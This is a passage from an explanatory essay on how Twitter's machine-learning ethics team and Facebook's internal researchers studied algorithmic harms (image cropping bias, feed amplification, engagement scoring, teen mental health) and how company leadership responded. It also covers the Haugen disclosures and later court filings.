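The celebrities in the audit were mostly Western, and Yee herself called its treatment of race overly simplified. But Twitter released the code, so outsiders could look for what the team had missed.

### A bounty for finding bias

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. Chowdhury wanted to do the same for algorithmic harm. She had thought of this three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the idea. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, also spoke to Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, who endorsed it in a tweet.

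Twitter's AI bias bounty contest ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021. The company gave entrants the cropping model and code and asked them to show harms that its own audit had not found (Twitter, 2021). Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the company awarded five prizes worth $7,000 in total, including a first prize of $3,500.

The hardest part was scoring the entries, because people disagree about what counts as harm, whereas a security flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. The team wrote a rubric that considered the type of harm, how much damage it did and how many users it affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, liked most of the rubric but objected to giving extra points to harms that affected more people. Small groups, such as trans people, can suffer the worst harm, and this rule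 gave entrants less reason to study them.

On the last evening the team had eight entries. By the next morning it had about four times as many and less than 48 hours to grade them. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won. He used photo beauty filters and found that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions of a face, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Other entrants found that the model tended to crop out people in wheelchairs and favored English text in memes over Arabic.

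The headlines were negative, as the team must have expected. But Twitter risked little, because it was already phasing out the model and had made the code public, which eased worries about trade secrets. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent program, but its official terms described it as a "one-off challenge".

### The amplification study

The third project examined how Twitter ranked the main feed, which mattered far more to its business than photo previews did. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 this group had nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) compared the control group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

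They measured how many people saw at least one tweet from a given set, such as all tweets by one party's legislators. Their measure of amplification can be written as:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of control users reached − 1) × 100%

A score of 0% means that ranking made no difference to a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. The researchers applied this measure to the accounts of 3,634 legislators in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Germany and Japan, using data from April to August 2020.

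Ranking increased the reach of every major party studied. In every country except Germany, it helped the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that feed ranking favors the extremes. For American news, sources with a strong right-wing slant gained slightly more than those on the left, but the pattern depended on whose ratings of media bias the researchers used.

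The party results are easy to misread, because individual politicians on the right gained no more than those on the left. Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose ranking brings 1,000 extra viewers to every member of two parties. A party whose members all gain the same 1,000 people gains 1,000 viewers, while a party whose members each gain different people gains many more.

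The experiment's two groups were also never fully separate, because people in the control group still saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking under study kept changing.

Nobody could say why the right gained more. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Williams said that the weights in the ranking formula might be partly responsible, but that Twitter had not intended a political effect. If right-wing politicians draw more comments, and the formula ranks posts with more comments higher, it isn't obvious what a company should change. Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted Twitter to engage in "social engineering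 of people's voices", though she didn't want unfair political bias in the feed either.

### Why Twitter published

These three projects show that companies do not always suppress or override research into the harms they cause. Twitter let its staff say publicly that its software favored white faces and that its feed amplified the political right more than the left, and it invited outsiders to look for further problems. In the same period, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, although Google disputes the reason.

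According to Platformer, Twitter's smaller size made openness easier. Google and Facebook each served billions of people, so a bad finding there could cause a global scandal, while nothing Twitter had published was likely to lead to a full congressional investigation. The fixes probably did little harm to Twitter's business, either. Showing whole photos meant fewer tweets on the screen, but there is no sign that it threatened engagement, and users liked it in tests. The amplification study proposed no fix. Nobody knows what Twitter would have done if the team had asked for a ranking change that measurably reduced use of the app, a request Facebook's integrity staff often made.

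Twitter could also benefit from being open. Chowdhury thought responsible machine learning could set a company apart if its leaders treated it as more than a way to avoid scrutiny. She had looked for such a company before taking the job and insisted on talking to "literally everybody". She was impressed by Twitter's response to the cropping complaints.

But the arrangement relied heavily on a few executives. When the bounty got stuck with the legal, security or marketing staff, Williams found it helpful to remind people that Agrawal supported it. Tech Brew observed that no law required Twitter to open its algorithms, so the contest "hinged on executives choosing to move forward with it." Platformer warned in late 2021 that budget cuts, personality conflicts or regulatory worries can end such teams even after leadership has praised their work.

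### The sale and the layoffs

Dorsey stepped down in November 2021, and Agrawal, one of the team's supporters, ran Twitter for the next year. Elon Musk signed a deal to buy the company in April 2022.

The sale of Twitter disrupted other research at the company even before the deal closed. Schiffer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart* describes a separate research team midway through a project to help troubled users when Musk made his bid. Some of the team's trouble had started earlier. The Verge, which published the same investigation, reports that Twitter fired the team's boss, design chief Dantley Davis, during a staff retreat in November 2021.

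Twitter's machine-learning ethics team sped up its publishing as Elon Musk's takeover approached. Business Insider's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* (2023) summarizes the account former employees gave Wired. One of them said the team had expected to lose its chance to publish once Musk arrived. Three weeks before the takeover, the team released a study of bias in content moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Several papers on misinformation and algorithms followed.

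On the evening of November 3, 2022, about a week after Musk took over, Twitter began laying off around half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Chowdhury posted a screenshot suggesting that she could no longer get into her work email. Lum wrote that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one". Twitter also dismissed its whole human rights team, and by January it was making further cuts to trust and safety (Wagner, 2023, *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*).

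Twitter's official reason for the layoffs was financial. An email to all staff, signed only "Twitter", called them "unfortunately necessary to ensure the company's success moving forward." According to press reports that Gizmodo collected, Musk had earlier considered cutting as much as 75% of the staff and wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on infrastructure. None of this was specific to the ethics team, and Twitter did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions about the team.

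Cost-cutting is a plausible explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that ethics research was among the first things technology companies cut as they turned to efficiency. They were cutting other research too. In the same month, Facebook's parent laid off a 50-person machine-learning team called Probability, whose work, as VentureBeat describes it, included chip design and statistical modeling and had nothing to do with criticizing the company. But Twitter cut half the company and all but one member of its small ethics team. The need for savings doesn't fully explain that difference, which also reflects a decision that Twitter could do without almost all of the team's work.

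Chowdhury suspected that distrust of the team's work lay behind the firings. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research center where she became a fellow, she said the team had been "rightfully worried" about the new leadership. She said people mistook the work of ethics teams for a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. The team's best-known political finding was that Twitter's ranking helped the right, which is not what one would expect from a team with a liberal agenda. She wrote about the takeover at greater length in The Atlantic, in an essay whose introduction warned of "unchecked power in tech" (Berkman Klein Center, *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside*, 2023). Kirsten Martin, an ethics scholar at Notre Dame, told TechPoint that the firings were no surprise, since Musk had bought Twitter to end its content moderation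 policies. That explanation fits the policy staff better than the ethics team, which audited algorithms and didn't moderate posts.

The evidence that distrust led to the team's being cut is therefore circumstantial. Chowdhury had good reason to be angry, and she was describing a general attitude more than anything Musk is known to have said about her team. But if Musk or his advisers had assumed that the team was political, they would have had little need to read its papers before cutting it.

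Pressure to grow is the weakest explanation for the cut, because Dorsey and Agrawal both faced it and neither closed the team. Twitter cut the team within about a week of the takeover, with no sign of a dispute over any particular finding or proposed fix, which suggests that management can stop internal research without objecting to its results. The change of owner mattered most, because it removed the executives who had protected the team and brought in an owner who wanted deep savings and had no commitment to it, though distrust may also have made the decision easier.

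### What stopped and what continued

Joan Deitchman, an engineering manager on the team, listed some of the work that ended with it, including research on amplification, tools for ethical AI, and a push to give users more choice over their feeds. Chowdhury had also wanted the company to find harms before users did, by using the risk tiers and training its engineers. An outside group can't easily take over that work, because the work requires access to models before they launch.

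Outsiders continued to study the feed, and later research included experiments on ranking itself. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared what participants saw in Twitter's ranked feed with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Musk's account gained far more from the ranking than any other. A news report at the time alleged that Twitter had changed its code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The audit could show that his reach was abnormal but not why. It had to rely on participants' timelines, whereas Huszár and colleagues could use a control group that Twitter had maintained for years.

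Bias bounties also continued outside Twitter. OECD OPSI lists the Bias Buccaneers project, whose first contest involved companies including Microsoft and Twitter. Humane Intelligence later announced ten more bias bounties, starting with one on whether a prompt would lead a language model to give a factual, biased or misleading answer. Belli went on to advise the European Commission on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data.

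## The documents Frances Haugen disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's internal risk research comes from Frances Haugen, who joined the company in 2019 after working as a product manager at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. She told a Senate subcommittee that she took the job because someone close to her had become radicalized online (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). At Facebook, she led product work on civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage.

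Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, Haugen copied presentations, research studies, strategy memos and employee discussion threads (The Washington Post, 2021). She did this by photographing her computer screen, according to Gizmodo. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* puts the total at tens of thousands of pages.

Haugen gave material to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about it in September 2021, and she filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Her lawyers sent redacted copies to Congress. A consortium of 17 news organizations reviewed those copies, as CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* recounts, and published many of its stories in late October. By then Haugen had revealed her name on television's *60 Minutes* and testified on October 5 at the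 hearing transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2021). Cameron and colleagues began releasing the files themselves to the public in April 2022, with outside academics and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union helping to remove private details and anything that might help people get around Facebook's defenses.

Haugen told the senators that Facebook's leaders knew how to make their products safer but refused because they put profit first. She made much the same charge to a House subcommittee that December, in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021). The files are much better evidence of what Facebook's researchers knew than of why executives turned them down.

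### How the MSI score worked

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and nobody at the company could fully explain why. Teams that studied the decline eventually suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts from friends. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor interaction with friends and family. He presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in training videos and memos, where employees worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both motives could be sincere. An employee in one training video cited an ethical duty to users and also warned that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

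Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI, was the score that put this plan into practice. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies, but the two accounts match on likes, reactions and comments. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so a five-word insult could qualify.

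Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Leaving out event replies, the score was roughly:

MSI = closeness × (likes + 5 × reactions and plain reshares + 30 × significant comments, messages and reshares)

Suppose one user posts a holiday photo and another posts an attack on a politician. The counts below are invented. All the responses come from friends, with closeness set at 1.

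| | Holiday photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 (200 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 20 "love" (100 points) | 60 "angry" (300 points) |
| Long comments | 5 (150 points) | 30 (900 points) |
| Total responses | 225 | 130 |
| MSI | 450 | 1,240 |

The photo pleased more people, but the attack scores almost three times as high because it started an argument. The closeness multiplier partly limited this effect. If all the responses to the attack had come from strangers, its score would fall to 372, below the photo's. If they had come from members of the same group, it would still score 620. In practice, the feed had to rank posts before most people had responded, so it used predicted interactions rather than final counts.

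Facebook chose the weights in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and found that who responded mattered more than how. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after such feedback, so the weights partly measured what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the work seemed limited because the document mentioned no survey about what the posts or comments said. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on a lot of internal and external research, and that the company had tested it three times before launch.

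The 2018 change worked as a business measure, at least for a while. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although according to a later internal note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the feed and revenue had both risen. Meta no longer uses the 2018 weights. Its *Facebook Feed AI system* lists many other predictions, including how likely a user is to scroll past a post.

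### What researchers found after the change

The first warnings came in summer 2018, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading while its videos and self-care articles struggled. A list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

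A Facebook researcher checked his claim in November 2018 by looking at links to BuzzFeed, and found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks. The pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is a correlation, and a shocking story could draw both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. But publishers could use the pattern to choose what to write next without knowing its cause. The researcher expected that some would pursue profit "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

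In April 2019 two researchers reported that European political parties had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were the surest way to get engagement. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and nobody ran an experiment on them, but parties in several countries made the same complaint, including some that had become more negative themselves and said they disliked it.

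The researchers thought reshares were a large part of the problem. They found misinformation and violent content far more common among reshared posts than elsewhere. They also found a benefit from MSI, because posts from close friends were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Reducing the advantage of reshares while keeping the preference for friends could in principle preserve that benefit.

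Facebook could change MSI quickly when it was losing users. In April 2018, three months after launch, the company found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video. By contrast, a data scientist proposed limits on deep reshares in April 2019, and Facebook launched its first change to the reshare boost for civic and health posts about a year later. The comparison is a little unfair because daily use is much easier to measure than misinformation, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

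### The downstream MSI decision

"Downstream MSI" was the boost for posts likely to be shared further down the chain. Suppose the formula gives a family photo 12 points for the user's own expected response and a political rumor 6. For the expected responses of the user's friends, and their friends, it adds 2 points to the photo and 20 to the rumor. The rumor then ranks higher, by 26 points to 14. Removing the downstream term puts the photo ahead, 12 to 6, without requiring Facebook to decide whether the rumor is true.

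Facebook adopted the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but it applied only to posts that a classifier recognized as civic or health-related. The civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence, so Facebook staff working on those countries wanted to test removing the term for every post. That would avoid relying on the classifier, but it would also change the ranking of posts such as birthday photos and recipes.

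In an April 2020 memo, Anna Stepanov described Zuckerberg's response to her team's proposal to expand the changes beyond those topics and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making them. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to a test, but not to a launch with a "material tradeoff" in MSI.

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who oversaw market and product strategy, told CBS News that the memo was a "perfect, straightforward example" of growth conflicting with safety. He is right that launch depended on engagement, but the stated condition concerned a *material* loss, and neither CBS News nor Hagey and Horwitz report how large the loss would have been. Refusing to give up 0.1% of engagement to reduce misinformation would be very different from refusing to give up 10%. On the evidence available, Zuckerberg rejected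 a broad launch and left the research open.

In August 2021, Facebook expanded its tests of a similar idea for political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, explained that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. The integrity staff had been arguing much the same thing. For political content, the original rejection therefore amounted to a delay. The research may not have been what changed Facebook's mind, because by 2021 user surveys also showed that people wanted less politics, and the company had faced months of criticism over the Capitol riot.

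TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* describes what appears to be the same April meeting, where integrity staff presented a list of "big ideas" for reducing bad content. Zuckerberg did approve several of them, including a plan to demote posts for individual users based on their own feedback.

The idea that stalled at that meeting concerned "manufactured virality", the practice of building a large audience by reposting posts that had already gone viral. Pages that did this accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. The presenters expected the plan to cause no drop in logins or likes. After Zuckerberg's feedback, they "deprioritized" it in favor of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, the Facebook spokesman, said that researchers did pursue it, that early results showed no significant effect,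 and that they were free to continue.

If Stone is right, this was an ordinary choice between research projects. TIME treats the decision as discouragement from senior leadership, which would make it a delay. Pressure for growth may have been a motive, since some researchers had warned that a crackdown might reduce MSI, but staff recorded the reason as doubt about the benefit. The presenters themselves had said they needed more research to establish that benefit.

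### The angry reaction

By comparison, fixing the problem with emoji reactions turned out to lose nothing. In 2017 an employee asked colleagues whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation.

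Facebook reduced the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for around October 1, 2020, to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook did not change.

Management adopted the fix three years after the first warning and about a year after its own data supported it. A simple concern for growth doesn't easily explain the delay, since the final change had no measurable effect on use. Managers may still have feared a loss, since they couldn't be sure of the effect until they tried it. One employee explained that Facebook was also being cautious about judging different emotions when it lowered the weight of all the reactions equally in early 2020. Public relations had some influence too. A July 2020 document records that staff discussed with the communications department whether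 a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

The change was also modest. In the example of the holiday photo and the political attack, removing the angry points would reduce the attack's score from 1,240 to 940, still more than double the photo's, because most of the attack's advantage came from the comments.

Even a fix that management had approved could fail for technical reasons, so a list of launched safeguards could overstate how many worked. Facebook often demoted a suspicious post by cutting its score in half. That works if posts have similar scores, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

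### "Carol" and group recommendations

In July 2019 a Facebook researcher wrote up an experiment called "Carol's Journey to QAnon". QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that Donald Trump was supposedly fighting. The researcher created an account for a fictional new user, engaged with what Facebook suggested, and recorded what it showed the account next. According to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), Facebook was recommending conspiracy theories to the account within two days. CBS News reports that after a few days Facebook showed it only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

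Facebook answered that this was a study of one hypothetical user. The objection has some force, because the researcher decided what Carol clicked on and one account can't show how many real people ended up where she did. But it can show that a short route there existed, and a company doesn't need a representative sample to act on that.

Neither CBS News nor The Markup mentions a particular fix that the researcher proposed and management refused, so the study is better evidence of what Facebook knew than of management overruling its staff. Facebook later moved to stop recommending political groups but had trouble carrying this out. In January 2021, The Markup reported that Facebook was still recommending partisan groups to a panel of users who shared their feeds with the publication.

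Haugen's files show that a team began investigating on the day the article appeared, and that staff sent the problem up for Zuckerberg to review. Staff found that servers and phones sometimes stored old recommendations for up to 48 hours. The company also judged whether a group was political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week came off the list and could be recommended again. In this case, management had adopted the policy and wanted it to work. Six months later, The Markup still found political groups in its panel's recommendations, though Facebook pointed out that the groups The Markup had flagged made up at most 0.2% of those recommended to the panel.

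### The Instagram surveys

The most famous number in the files comes from a March 2020 presentation, in which researchers reported that 32% of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they were unhappy with their bodies. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) quoted it near the top of *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. They also quoted a blunter slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

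The 32% figure covers only teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, not all teenage girls or all girls on Instagram. The one-in-three figure comes from a survey that Facebook's researchers presented internally in November 2019. They randomly assigned each respondent six yes-or-no questions about "hard life moments" in the past 30 days, such as loneliness, trouble sleeping or unhappiness with their bodies, which could have happened anywhere. Anyone who answered yes to at least one question then got more questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no effect. So only girls who had already reported a problem with body image were asked how Instagram affected it. The March 2020 wording includes the same condition, and the matching figures suggest that it describes the same survey.

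*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), written in Facebook's defense by its then head of research, gives more of the answers. The table shows what girls who reported each problem said about Instagram's effect on it. In the last two rows, the figure for "worse" is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Problem | Better | No effect | Worse |
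|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt. The exception was body image, where two-thirds of the girls still reported either an improvement or no effect. Among boys, more thought Instagram had helped on all 12. Wells and colleagues did mention that Facebook's researchers considered the effects manageable for most teenagers, but readers could hardly have inferred the slide's other results from the headline.

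When Facebook released the slides, it added a comment to almost every one. Fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over six countries, had answered the questions about body image. Even with a random sample of that size, the 32% would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers hadn't corrected for people who declined to answer. The teenagers also had to judge for themselves what Instagram had caused. A girl who feels bad about her body may blame Instagram when the cause is school, or may not notice an effect that Instagram does have.

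These weaknesses apply equally to the answers that favored Facebook. Raychoudhury wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens", a few paragraphs after writing that the research did not measure causes. Girls' opinions are no better evidence that Instagram helps them than that it harms them. At most, the survey shows that many struggling girls felt helped and that a sizable minority of those with body-image problems felt worse, which would be a reasonable basis for a better study.

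The claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this was "unprompted", came from a different presentation, dated October 2019. It was based on focus groups with 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Facebook notes in its comments that researchers recruited them because they had had bad experiences, and that the discussion guide asked how social media might make someone's mental health worse, which makes "unprompted" a questionable description. The same project included a survey of about 2,600 teenagers, which led to a report that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. The chart left out teenagers who had problems but said that none of them began on Instagram, and Facebook estimated that this roughly doubled the percentages. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16 said they had suicidal thoughts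 that began on Instagram.

Facebook's criticism of the early numbers is largely correct, but the company was wrong to suggest that its research relied only on small samples. In 2021 its researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and compared their answers with records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen. According to a summary by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, one of these later studies found that 34% of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram, compared with 23% of all users. The researchers also found that about a third of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance regardless of Instagram. A larger sample makes such figures more precise, but it doesn't separate the app's effect from the insecurities girls already have.

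Management's response to this work is less clear. Facebook pointed to new resources on body image, a way to report posts about eating disorders, and a control for sensitive content in Explore, the page of recommended posts. It was also testing a prompt to take a break. These count as modest adoptions. In March 2021 researchers suggested a much larger change to the product, which was to show users less celebrity content about fashion and beauty and more content from close friends. A colleague questioned the idea on the message board, and without a recorded decision it doesn't fit any of the five outcomes. One former Instagram researcher described the incentives this way: "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

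Facebook's secrecy about its research is easier to document than decisions to override it. In August 2021 two senators asked the company for its research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent a six-page letter without any of the studies, saying it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion. Its executives had earlier told the public that the effects on teenagers were probably small or even positive. Product managers can still act on a study that is withheld from Congress, but outsiders have no way to notice if they don't.

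### Facebook's replies

Facebook argued that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions. It also accused reporters of picking quotations that made complicated questions seem to have one right answer. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, quotes Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management: "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." The company said it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it. Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Civic Integrity, calculated that the $13 billion was about 4% of revenue, according to Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different*.

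Before Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes*, Facebook defended MSI in a memo to staff, later published as *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued that polarization in the United States had been rising for decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people used Facebook. It said any increase in posts from a "rogue uncle" was a side effect of people seeing more from family. It also listed safeguards, including the removal of billions of fake accounts, and said the prevalence of hate speech had dropped to about 0.05%.

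Much of this reply does not address what Facebook's own researchers had claimed, which was that the ranking rewarded negative posts and gave politicians a reason to write more of them. That can be true even if Facebook is a minor cause of polarization. A large safety budget does not show that the claim is wrong either, since the company could spend billions on removing fake accounts and still refuse to change the ranking formula.

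Bickert's denial is too sweeping, because the April 2020 memo records at least one safety proposal that would not go ahead if it reduced engagement too much. Haugen also overstated her case when she told the Senate that Facebook "consistently" resolved conflicts between profit and safety in favor of profit, since her own files include the change for civic and health posts and the removal of the angry reaction's weight. A more careful company statement, that Facebook does not "systematically and willfully ignore" inconvenient research, fits the documents better than either claim, though it sets a low standard for the company.

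Some Facebook employees complained to Platformer that nobody was demanding the internal research of YouTube, Twitter or TikTok. The complaint was fair, since Facebook was in trouble partly because it had hired people to study these questions and let them write down their findings. Platformer pointed out that a natural response would be to do less research, a subject Zuckerberg took up in an email that became public through litigation. In its comments on the Instagram slides, Facebook called one of its researchers' headlines "myopic" and suggested that another slide might be "sensationalizing" the results. A researcher who read those comments would probably write the next report more cautiously, or not put it in writing at all.

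### What a whistleblower's selection can't show

Haugen copied what alarmed her, so her collection is a poor guide to how often management refused recommendations. For example, if researchers made 1,000 recommendations and management refused 100, a worried employee might copy half of the refusals because they are shocking, and 5% of the other 900 because they happen to be nearby. She would leave with 50 refusals and 45 acceptances. Refusals would make up more than half of her files, although management refused only 10% of the recommendations. Reporters would then choose the most striking of those documents, which would raise the proportion of refusals further.

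The numbers in the example are invented, and Haugen's files are more varied than it might suggest. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) includes a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably", wrote that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and argued that ranking had made friendship on Facebook less valuable and less personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Someone who wanted only to embarrass the company might have left that presentation out. Boland, who worked at Facebook for more than a decade, thought the documents matched his experience, though he had quit over his concerns and was hardly neutral.

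Haugen's selection of documents weakens some conclusions more than others. One authentic memo is enough to establish that Zuckerberg set a condition on one proposal, whatever she left out. Determining how often he did so would require all the launch-review records from a fixed period, not just a selection of alarming memos.

The photographs also leave out whatever Haugen didn't open. Staff planning the experiment in at-risk countries wrote that removing downstream MSI had proven effects on misinformation and linked to the results, but nobody outside Facebook can follow a link in a photograph. Those results may well have included the sizes of the benefit and of the engagement loss, the two numbers that would show whether the April 2020 decision was reasonable.

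A memo may not give the real reason for a decision. Stepanov was summarizing Zuckerberg's views for colleagues who wanted to know whether to continue their work. "He is worried about MSI" answers them briefly, and it may be the whole truth. But Facebook's Public Policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes too, and a worry about how publishers or politicians would react could have influenced the decision without appearing in her note. A manager who cares mostly about growth could also ask for a "clearer integrity impact" because that sounds better. Stepanov's memo is one person's account of what another person wanted, but it is stronger evidence than most because it is specific, she wrote it soon after the meeting, and she had no obvious reason to make Zuckerberg look worse to his own staff.

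## Court records and sworn testimony

Thousands of families, school districts and state governments have sued Meta and other social media companies over harm to young users. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the consolidated federal cases in Oakland, California, and other cases are in state courts. Much of the newer evidence about Meta's internal risk research comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath.

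Discovery makes up for some of the weaknesses of a leak. Haugen copied documents that she had access to and thought important. A plaintiff can demand every message on a subject, including routine ones, and Meta can submit documents that make its decisions look better. At trial, Meta's lawyers can also cross-examine a former employee and produce past emails that contradict the testimony.

The public often first sees a company's internal documents in a plaintiff's brief, which may quote one sentence from a long report. School districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed such a brief in November 2025. The filings cited testimony by Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, according to the Colorado television station KOAA. She testified that an account could collect 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Meta suspended it at the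 17th.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the company now removes accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025)). His description of current policy doesn't contradict Jayakumar's account of the past. Readers couldn't check his claim about the plaintiffs' evidence because the documents behind the brief were not public. Meta had asked the court to strike them, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

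### Project Mercury

The same brief describes a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people "deactivated" Facebook. Those who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. According to the brief, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result, saying internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

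Some staff disagreed. One researcher wrote that the Nielsen study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about what they knew about cigarettes. A brief written for the other side would be unlikely to mention any colleagues who supported the decision.

Stone's public reply was that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. The internal remark about the media suggests which flaw the company had in mind, namely expectation effects. In a drug trial, the control group can take a dummy pill, so patients don't know whether they are getting the drug. Researchers can't give anyone a dummy Facebook. People who quit know that they have quit, and by 2020 they had been reading for years that Facebook was bad for them. Someone who expects to feel better after quitting may report feeling better even if Facebook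 had done no harm. Assigning people at random doesn't solve this, because the expectation comes with the treatment:

measured improvement = effect of leaving Facebook + effect of expecting to feel better

The experiment measures only the sum. This serious objection also applies to published deactivation studies, but it is a reason to run a better study. Researchers could ask participants beforehand what they expect, then check whether those who expected no benefit also improved. They could also track outcomes that depend less on opinions about Facebook, such as sleep.

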